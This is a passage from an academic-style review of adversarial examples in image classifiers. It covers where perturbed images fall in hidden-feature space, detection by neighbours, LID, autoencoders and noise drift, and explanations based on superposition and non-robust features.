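The tests used small networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. A clean image's neighbours mostly have the same label. An adversarial example tends to have neighbours from its true class in the early layers and from the wrong class in the later ones. On the traffic signs, its early neighbours also had a wider mix of labels than those of a clean image. Most adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.5, but the network often gave the wrong label a probability above 0.9.

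The results again varied by attack. Images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small perturbation, had the fewest neighbours with the wrong label. The neighbour test failed more often on images from the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that these images encode some real characteristics of the wrong class.

### Imitating the features of an unrelated image

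The attacks so far aim at a label, and the features end up wherever that takes them. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at the features directly. They chose a source image $I_s$ to perturb and an unrelated guide image $I_g$ to imitate, and solved

$$\min_{I}\; \|\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|I-I_s\|_\infty \le \delta,$$

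where $\phi_k$ gives the features at layer $k$. The limit $\delta$ was usually 10 brightness steps out of 255. The label plays no part in the formula. The result still looks like the source to a person, and the guide is not visible in it.

Most of the experiments used the 4,096-unit last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. With $\delta = 10$, the distance from the perturbed image's features to the guide's was, on average, 12% of the original distance between source and guide. In a test of 100 random pairs, the network assigned 95 of the perturbed images to the guide's class and none to the source's.

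The perturbed image and its guide also usually had the same nearest neighbours. The researchers compared the three training images nearest to the perturbed image, leaving out the guide, with the three nearest to the guide. In CaffeNet the two sets were identical for 71% of pairs, and they shared at least two images for 95%. In five other networks the sets were identical for 72 to 91% of pairs.

To test whether such features are typical of natural images, Sabour and colleagues took 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours as a reference group and scored the perturbed image in two ways. One score is its likelihood under a Gaussian model that is centred on the guide and takes its main directions from the reference group. The other compares directions. If $x_1,\dots,x_{15}$ are the features of the reference images, $g$ those of the guide and $z$ those of the image under test, it is

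$$\Omega(z,g)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\cos\big(x_i-z,\;x_i-g\big).$$

A value of 1 means that the reference images lie in the same directions from $z$ as from $g$. On both scores, the perturbed images compared well with natural neighbours of the guide outside the reference group. The researchers concluded that the perturbed features are inliers, indistinguishable from those of natural images.

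Both scores, however, improve as an image gets closer to the guide, and the attack minimises that distance. Suppose a natural neighbour, the guide and a reference image are all equally far apart. The angle at the reference image is then 60 degrees, so the neighbour's cosine is 0.5. A perturbed image a third as far from the guide, displaced at right angles to the line between the guide and the reference image, has a cosine of 0.95, even if natural images don't vary in that direction. The Gaussian model has a similar weakness. Fifteen images define at most 14 directions, and the model treats the other 4,082 alike, so it can't tell which of those are directions in which natural images don't vary. The tests show that the perturbed image is in a region full of natural images, but they are much weaker evidence that its exact position is natural.

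Where a perturbed image lies depends on the attack's objective. The label attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which only has to produce a new label, gave images that were not close to their nearest neighbours, and a Gaussian model centred on the nearest neighbour fitted them poorly. These images also kept more of the source's active units than those from the imitation attack. At the last hidden layer, the units active in both the source and the perturbed image made up 39% of those active in either one, compared with 12% for the imitation attack.

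Imitation is harder at early layers. At CaffeNet's second convolutional layer, the same $\delta$ reduced the distance to the guide by only a third. Papernot and McDaniel had the same difficulty when they used this attack on the first layer of their networks. It changed their neighbour method's label for 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers. But the perturbation budgets were large (0.3 and 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), and the successful images looked ambiguous or showed the wrong digit. Sabour and colleagues report that the attack often failed on small images, including some from CIFAR-10, unless they raised $\delta$ until traces of the guide became visible. Their result may therefore not hold for most of the networks in the similarity-matrix studies.

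A network doesn't need to be trained for a perturbed image to imitate another image's features. When the researchers gave CaffeNet random orthonormal weights, the perturbed image still came within 12% of its original distance from the target at the last hidden layer. So the ability to move features close to an arbitrary target seems to come partly from the architecture.

### Local density and dimensionality

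A perturbed image could have neighbours of the right class that are arranged around it in an unusual way. Kernel density measures how crowded the region around the image is by adding up a contribution from every clean image, with closer images contributing more. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours on a flat surface and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

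Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest clean images (these are distances, unrelated to the ratios above):

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

If an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of $r_i/r_4$ are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their mean is −0.592, and the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the negative reciprocal of that mean, 1.7. For neighbours at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8, the mean distance is still 2.5, but the mean logarithm is −0.117 and the estimate is 8.5. LID is higher when the distances are closer to equal. Multiplying all the distances by ten doesn't change the estimate, so LID does not measure how far away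 the neighbours are.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID. They argue that such an image lies just outside the surface that natural images form, and that its neighbours come from several classes and so spread over more dimensions than neighbours from one class would. A high estimate doesn't prove this, because any image well apart from a tight cluster will have a high LID. For example, if an image lies beyond the end of a straight line of clean images, at distances of 9.4, 9.6, 9.8 and 10 from them, the estimate is about 33, although the clean images occupy a single dimension.

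They computed LID at every layer, using batches of 100 clean images, and trained a simple classifier on the values to tell adversarial examples from clean images and from images with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations. The table gives the classifier's detection scores on CIFAR-10. The scale is the same as for Yun and colleagues' detector, and guessing would score 50.

| Attack | Kernel density | LID |
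|---|---|---|
| Single step (fast gradient) | 64.92 | 82.38 |
| Small steps until the label changes | 68.38 | 82.51 |
| 50 small steps, without stopping early | 98.70 | 99.78 |
| Changes to the most influential pixels | 85.77 | 95.87 |
| Optimisation for a small perturbation (Carlini–Wagner) | 91.35 | 98.94 |

LID did better against every attack. The second and third rows use the same attack and differ only in when it stops, yet the kernel density score rises from 68 to 99. How unusual an adversarial image looks therefore depends on how far the attack continues after it has succeeded.

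How well LID worked also depended heavily on the layer. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, it hardly distinguished adversarial images from clean ones in the convolutional layers. It began to do so in the fully connected layers near the end, and worked best on the ten output probabilities, which are not hidden features. Random noise left the LID of those probabilities about the same as for clean images.

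*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) shows that the result is sensitive to the attack's settings. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence parameter, which sets how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others. At a confidence of 0, the attack can stop just past the decision boundary, and LID scored 99.05 on CIFAR-10. The score fell to 83.24 at a confidence of 20 and 82.87 at 40, even though Lu and colleagues trained a new detector for each setting. A single detector trained on all the settings together did worse.

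This may be because LID is computed from the network's output. A network usually gives one class nearly all the probability on a clean image, but it gives two classes nearly equal probability on an image just past a boundary. That image's output lies away from the clean ones, which raises its LID. At higher confidence, the output looks like that of a clean image. The attack with 50 steps doesn't fit this explanation, because it goes far past the boundary and LID still detects nearly all its images. It may overshoot the region where clean images lie, but neither paper tests this.

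Adversarial images transferred from another network were also hard to detect. Lu and colleagues made adversarial digits on one network, using a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack that favours changing few pixels, and tested them on another. With the attack's confidence setting at 40, the second network labelled less than 2% of the digits correctly, but LID flagged only 31% as adversarial.

### Why studies disagree about whether adversarial features are typical

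Autoencoders offer a more direct test of whether features look natural. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a shorter code and reconstructs the input from that code. One trained only on clean features should reconstruct unusual ones poorly. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained an autoencoder on the features after each block of a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet. They treat the reconstruction error as the distance from the surface on which natural features lie, and the length of the code vector as a measure of how extreme the position on that surface is. Yun and colleagues also use a reconstruction error, but theirs measures consistency between layers.

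As Wójcik and colleagues increased the perturbation budget, the reconstruction error rose more than the length of the code. They conclude that adversarial examples mainly move off the surface rather than along it. The two quantities have different units, so this comparison depends on how much each varies among clean images. The error was also much more useful than code length for detecting adversarial examples, which supports their conclusion.

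The layer at which perturbed images left the normal range depended on the attack. Images made with the fast gradient sign method left it after the first block, while those made with DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and PGD stayed within it for several blocks and became distinguishable only near the end. A researcher who checked only the middle of the network would therefore have judged the PGD images typical.

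Which attacks produce the most unusual images depends on the measure. With autoencoders, the single-step attack stands out earliest, but LID had its lowest score on that attack and nearly its highest on Carlini–Wagner. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) found the reverse of the LID ranking using features from a separate network: detection was good for the fast gradient sign method, PGD and AutoAttack, and worse for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. The paper's explanation is that Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations follow the edges in the picture, while the others look like noise, to which the separate network is sensitive. The rankings aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different networks and budgets.

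An image can be typical by its nearest neighbours but an outlier by its reconstruction error. Suppose the natural images near a guide differ from it by about 10 units, nearly all in a few dozen directions, and by only 0.1 in the remaining directions taken together. An imitation attack places an image exactly on the guide except for a displacement of 1 in those remaining directions. Its distance to each neighbour is then about 10.05 instead of 10, so it almost certainly has the same neighbours as the guide, and its LID barely changes. But the displacement is ten times the usual size in the remaining directions, so a good autoencoder should reconstruct the image poorly.

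The results of Sabour and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Ma and colleagues. Imitating a natural image's features puts the perturbed image among that image's neighbours by design. An attack on the label is not designed to do this, and where its images end up depends on its loss, budget and stopping rule. A claim that adversarial features are typical or atypical needs to specify the attack, the layer and the measure.

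### Stability under added noise

Researchers can also probe an image's position by adding random noise and observing how far its features move. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) added noise but tracked the predicted label instead of the features. Adversarial images usually kept their wrong label under moderate noise and lost it only under much stronger noise, so they are not isolated points surrounded by correctly classified images.

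Recent work measures image features directly, mostly in CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reported that weak noise moves the features of adversarial images less than those of clean images, and called this "false stability". *FPT-Noise* (2025) also found that adversarial and clean images respond at different rates as the noise changes.

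Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, extended the measurement to much stronger noise. For an image $x$ and a noisy copy $T(x)$, they define the drift as

$$\tau(x) = \|F(x)-F(T(x))\|_2,$$

where $F$ gives CLIP's image features. They attacked the model with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255 and averaged the drift over eight image datasets. Under weak noise, adversarial images drifted slightly less than clean ones. As the noise grew, the two curves crossed, and adversarial images then drifted considerably more. The same reversal occurred with Gaussian noise, and strong changes of colour or geometry also moved adversarial images further. The higher drift under strong noise persisted for attacks that target only the image features, without using a label.

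Malik and colleagues explain this by supposing that the attack moves an image into a small, fragile region away from natural images. Weak noise leaves it there, but strong noise pushes it out. They cite the direction of the movement as support, since strong noise moved adversarial images close to clean images with the same noise. Many also regained their correct label. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image raised accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 60.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to about 65.5%.

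These results also allow a simpler explanation of the high drift. If strong noise erases most of the perturbation's effect, the features move back toward where they were before the attack, and the drift mostly reflects how far the attack had moved them. The region around the image then doesn't have to be especially fragile. This explanation doesn't account for the low drift under weak noise, which the idea of a local region still explains better.

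Strong noise separates clean and adversarial images better than weak noise. An existing defence alters an image only if its drift under weak noise is suspiciously low. When Malik and colleagues changed it to alter images with high drift under stronger noise instead, clean accuracy rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and accuracy under attack stayed at about 70%. It left about 90% of clean images unaltered. They chose the threshold on the same eight datasets that they used to measure these results, but the defence also improved on ImageNet and four variants of it.

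In two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, clean and adversarial images drifted by about the same amount under noise. Malik and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training removes the fragile regions. The same result would follow if attacks moved these models' features less, because noise would then have a smaller shift to reverse. Comparing standard and adversarially trained models on images whose features the attack moved equally far would distinguish the two explanations.

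In the main experiments, the attacker did not know about the drift test. Detectors built on differences between clean and adversarial features have often failed against attackers who accounted for them. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* reports such failures for six recent CLIP defences.

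## Testing explanations of why perturbations succeed

The measurements so far show where an attack moves an image's features, but not why such a small change in the pixels moves them there. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network packs many features into few dimensions. Another is faint patterns in the training images that predict the label but that people don't notice. Some perturbations may also exploit accidental flaws of a single network. All three explanations can be true at once, because an attack needs only one weakness, but they have different implications for the hidden features.

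### Superposition and interference

Networks often seem to represent a property of an image, such as having wheels, as a direction in a layer's activation space. In research on superposition, "feature" means one such property, not the whole activation vector. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the activation vector is approximately

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

A layer with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than $d$ features in that layer must use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, so its class directions can't all be at right angles.

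Overlap has a cost when later layers read a feature. If the directions have length 1, the readout of feature $j$ is

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference from other features. Suppose feature $j$ has a cosine of 0.1 with each of 50 other features. A natural image that activates two of them at strength 1 adds 0.2 to the readout. An attacker who activates all 50 at strength 0.1 adds 0.5. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a network can learn a negative constant to cancel small amounts of interference, but an attacker can coordinate many weak activations so that their interference exceeds this constant. The attacker can then repeat this at the next layer.

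This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many small pixel changes add up. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a refinement of that explanation. In their account, near-linearity lets small changes accumulate, and the overlaps between features determine which changes accumulate most effectively.

### The best perturbation in a linear network

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task for which they could compute the right answer after any change to the input. Each input lists some amounts of evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the true class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input $x$ to $m$ dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, and then computes the class scores:

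$$h = W_e x, \qquad z = W_d h.$$

Row $c$ of $W_d$ is the vector $w_c$ that reads the evidence for class $c$. The trained networks were more than 95% accurate.

For a perturbation $\delta$ of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$, the choice that most improves class $t$ relative to class $s$ is

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

The proof is short. The perturbation changes $h$ by $W_e\delta$, so it changes the lead of class $t$ over class $s$ by

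$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot W_e\delta = \delta\cdot W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors of fixed length is largest when they are parallel.

Column $i$ of $W_e$ is the direction $v_i$ that input $i$ contributes to $h$, so the best attack changes input $i$ in proportion to $v_i\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. This attack also changes the evidence for an unrelated third class whenever that class overlaps more with one of the classes $s$ and $t$ than with the other.

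Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two models that each fit three classes into two dimensions, with one input per class and $w_c = v_c$. Both have $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0,1)$. The third direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ in Model A and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ in Model B. An attacker starts with an input that has evidence of 0.5 for class 1, 0.6 for class 2 and none for class 3, and wants class 1 to score higher than class 2.

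| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction of change | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 1.41) |
| Length at which the two scores are equal | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| Evidence at that point | (0.55, 0.55, 0) | (0.525, 0.575, 0.035) |
| Class with most evidence | Tie between 1 and 2 | Still class 2 |

In Model A, class 3 overlaps equally with the other two classes, so changing the evidence for class 3 doesn't affect which of them scores higher. Class 1 overtakes class 2 only when it has more evidence. In Model B, adding evidence for class 3 raises class 1's score and lowers class 2's. The attack succeeds sooner and the true class doesn't change, so the result is an adversarial example. Both models compress three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine which attacks work.

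### Tests on the artificial task

Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations PGD found with the ones the formula predicts. The mean cosine between them was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine of about zero.

This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears. PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient has the same form as the formula when one wrong class is the main rival. The proof also doesn't assume that the class directions overlap. The cosines therefore mainly confirm that PGD solves a linear problem well. With a ReLU added to the output, the cosines were still 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger networks. Attacks that don't compute gradients are a more independent check. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, an attack that estimates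 the gradient from changes in the output had a cosine of 0.79 with the prediction, and Square Attack had 0.55.

Better evidence comes from changing the amount of superposition. With as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no attack that changed the label without changing the true class. With fewer dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

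| Size of the hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Each row also adds classes from left to right, which makes the task harder but can't account for the whole decline. A network with ten classes in five dimensions scored 87.2%, far more than one with six classes in two dimensions. In another experiment, the researchers forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

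### Why attacks transfer between networks

If the overlaps determine the best perturbation, an attack should transfer to a second network that arranges its features in the same way. The second network may have rotated the whole arrangement, because replacing $W_e$ by $RW_e$ and every $w_c$ by $Rw_c$, with $R$ orthogonal, leaves the formula unchanged:

$$(RW_e)^{\top}R(w_t-w_s) = W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

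Unlike the reflection in the four-image example, this rotation includes the readout vectors, so it changes no labels.

Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations in the training data to control how similar the arrangements were. Networks tend to represent features that often occur together in directions that interfere little, so strong correlations leave fewer possible arrangements. For each kind of data, the researchers trained ten networks from different starting weights. They compared every pair of networks by correlating the cosines between class directions in one with those in the other. The transfer rates come from networks with seven classes in two dimensions, and the similarity scores come from networks with six classes.

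| Training data | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 0.18 | 5% |
| Inputs correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Inputs correlated in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The result fits the explanation, but the three groups differ in their data as well as their geometry, and some kinds of input may be easier to attack in any network. Comparing pairs of networks within one group, where the data are the same, would isolate the effect of geometry.

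### Superposition in vision transformers

To test the theory on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow linear layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. They then made two lists for each successful attack from class $s$ to class $t$. The first gives the effect of the pixel change on the score of every class $c$, estimated from the gradient $g_c$ of that score with respect to the pixels. The second uses only the final layer's weights:

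$$\text{effect}_c = g_c\cdot\delta, \qquad \text{prediction}_c = w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s).$$

They correlated the lists after removing $s$ and $t$, whose scores any attack has to change. In one example, a perturbation that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the weights. These are the averages for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255. Overlap is the mean absolute cosine between class vectors.

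| Bottleneck | Overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 dimensions | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 dimensions | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 dimensions | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the class vectors overlap less. The same trend appeared on three other datasets, at larger budgets, and in two other architectures. One of these, a ResNet-50, had a clean accuracy of at least 94.5% at every width, so poor accuracy in the narrow networks doesn't explain the trend.

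Some of this effect would arise from the number of dimensions alone. A successful attack has to move the features forward along $w_t-w_s$. If the shift were otherwise random, its average cosine with that direction would be 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. When the class vectors are evenly spread, the correlation between the two lists across all classes is approximately this cosine. The narrowest network's correlation of 0.89 is still well above the chance level of about 0.64, so its attacks do follow the predicted direction.

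The last column of the table is a greater problem for superposition as a general explanation. Widening the bottleneck cut the overlap to a fifth, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Of the images each network labelled correctly before the attack, at most about 20% were still labelled correctly afterwards when the bottleneck had two dimensions, and 15% when it had ten. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose much more with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%, and Stevinson and colleagues see this difference as evidence that vulnerability is not just a side effect of low capacity. But the small gain under attack also shows that overlap at the final layer can't be the main reason these networks are vulnerable. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but the experiment didn't measure it.

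Neural collapse leads to the same conclusion. In a collapsed network, the ten class vectors are separated by equal angles that are as large as possible, so their mean absolute cosine is 1/9, or 0.11, almost exactly the overlap at ten dimensions. Any class other than $s$ and $t$ then has the same cosine with $w_s$ as with $w_t$, so its predicted effect is zero. Interference from these other classes therefore can't help the attacker at the final layer, yet attacks reduced the accuracy of Su and colleagues' collapsed networks to zero.

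Ordinary networks may compress their features even without an explicit bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with 384 dimensions before the final layer and increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong weight decay thus affected the form of the attacks much as an explicit bottleneck did. The comparison doesn't show whether the compressed networks were also easier to attack.

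The arrangement of class vectors was similar across training runs, with similar classes such as cat and dog close together. This could explain why attacks transfer between networks with the same training data. However, when a transformer pretrained on 14 million other images reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its class vectors took a different order in each run.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. They suggest that superposition may be the main weakness where capacity is limited and matter less elsewhere.

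### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If overlapping features make a network vulnerable, training it to resist attacks should reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis first studied this link in small networks that encode 100 input features in 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them per hidden unit, and an attack of fixed relative size caused larger errors. Vulnerability dipped at one point in this range, where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

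Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. With adversarial training, Gorton and Lewis could compare networks trained on equally sparse features. This training reduced the number of features per hidden unit, and in the example they examined closely, the average interference was half that of the ordinary network. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis infer that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the amount, which is consistent with the contrast between Model A and Model B.

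The true features of large networks are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different attack strengths. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

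Gorton and Lewis take the lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But robust training might instead make activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. They had no way to change superposition directly in a large network, so this experiment tests only whether robustness affects superposition, not whether superposition affects robustness.

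Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They too used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly the activation spreads across the dictionary. If entry $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all activation, the effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

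Four equally active entries give $F=4$. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, $F$ is 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In small networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with one taken directly from the weights.

In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the effective number of features by up to 50% in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep layers. The increase disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width. In smaller networks, adversarial training as much as doubled the count when there were two classes to distinguish, and reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with capacity to spare becomes robust by adding features, while one with little to spare drops some.

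The two studies may not conflict. ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, so by this account a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet should lose features. The studies also use different measures, and Bereska and colleagues warn that theirs depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is suitable only for comparisons. Neither measure directly captures how features overlap with the difference between two class vectors, which is what matters to an attacker. A network could store more features and still be safer if the new ones interfered less with that difference. The deep layers of the CIFAR-10 network do show that robustness does not always require fewer features.

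### The features that attacks activate

An attack that works through interference should activate many features weakly. Gorton and Lewis counted the active dictionary entries for 100,000 images per condition:

| Stage of ResNet18 | Clean | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
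| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, PGD images had 2.8 times as many active features as clean ones. If the attack had turned each image into an ordinary member of the wrong class, the count should have stayed near 126. The perturbed images therefore seem to combine features in ways that natural images don't, even if their average lies in the direction of the wrong class.

Another possible explanation for the increase in active features is that PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which could make activations unusually strong and push many more dictionary entries above zero. The single-step attack hardly changed the number of active features in the last stage. Comparing the number just after the label changes with the number at the end of the PGD attack would show how much of the increase is needed to change the label.

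Stevinson and colleagues did a preliminary check of whether such dictionaries capture what makes an attack work. They replaced one layer's activations in a CLIP image encoder with the autoencoder's reconstruction, using only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. At layers 2, 5 and 8, the reconstruction restored the correct label for 1 or 2% of adversarial images. At layer 11 it restored the correct label for 11%, but also made the model mislabel 14% of clean images. The dictionary features therefore carry most of the harmful change, but the researchers don't identify which features are responsible.

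### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the cause in the data. They use "feature" for any number $f(x)$ that one can compute from an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

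$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse it.

An invented example shows why training would favour such features. Suppose two independent measurements follow normal distributions. The first averages $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The first alone gives 84% accuracy, the second alone gives 98%, and the best weighted sum of both gives 99%. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 cuts the weighted sum's accuracy to 8%, whereas a classifier that used only the first measurement would still be 79% accurate. Standard training rewards only accuracy on clean data, so it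 favours the weighted sum even though it is more fragile.

To find out whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong:

1. Take a training image and choose a target class.
2. Perturb the image slightly until a standardly trained network assigns it to that class.
3. Make the target class its new label, although a person still sees the original object.
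4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that gave every image in a class the same wrong label. They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
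| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the more convincing result. Under this rule, a network that learned from the visible objects would call every dog by the same wrong name and score close to zero on the test images. With random targets, the visible objects should be uninformative, but the perturbations can also shift robust patterns slightly towards the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite Goh, who found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy.

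The perturbations therefore contain patterns that also occur in natural images of the target class, so they should move an image's hidden features towards that class. This is consistent with the regrouping in standardly trained networks. It could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbed images made for a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

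In their other main experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They started from randomly chosen images and adjusted the pixels until an adversarially trained network's penultimate vector matched that of a given training image. A new network trained on the resulting images in the standard way had considerable accuracy under attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got only 2.0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that non-robust features remained in the supposedly robust images. The experiment supports a link between the data and robustness, but filtering the data this way doesn't come close to replacing adversarial training.

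### Flaws of a single network

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust features need not explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran constructed perturbations designed not to transfer to other networks. When he relabelled the perturbed images and trained a new network on them, it did not learn the original task. Crawford and colleagues reproduced this result and call such examples bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

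They also tested how each kind of adversarial example responds to the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. A network learns to ignore these changes, so an image with real evidence for the target class should keep its label. Both sets below come from targeted attacks, with a budget of 16/255 for the ordinary examples.

| After a random change to the image | Keeps the target label | Returns to the original label |
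|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD examples | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Examples designed not to transfer | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The two sets differ in kind. To estimate how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks from different starting weights and averaged their outputs. If a perturbation also changed this average greatly, they attributed its success to patterns in the data. If it hardly changed the average, they counted it as a bug. In standardly trained networks, a sizeable share of successful attacks with small budgets were bugs, while attacks with larger budgets mostly exploited patterns in the data. Attacks on a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 needed a budget of about 32/255, four times the usual limit, to manipulate those patterns strongly.

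This classification assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that separately trained networks learn the same patterns. Superposition is one reason they might not. In the artificial task with independent inputs, only 5% of attacks transferred between networks, because each network had arranged its features differently. The measure would count nearly all of those attacks as bugs because they don't transfer, even though they have a systematic cause and follow a precise rule within each network.

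### Perturbations that dominate the image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network when added to most images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, asked whether such a pattern has features of its own. They ran the image, the perturbation and their sum through VGG19 separately, then correlated the sum's 1,000 class scores with those of each part. The part with the higher correlation contributes more to the output.

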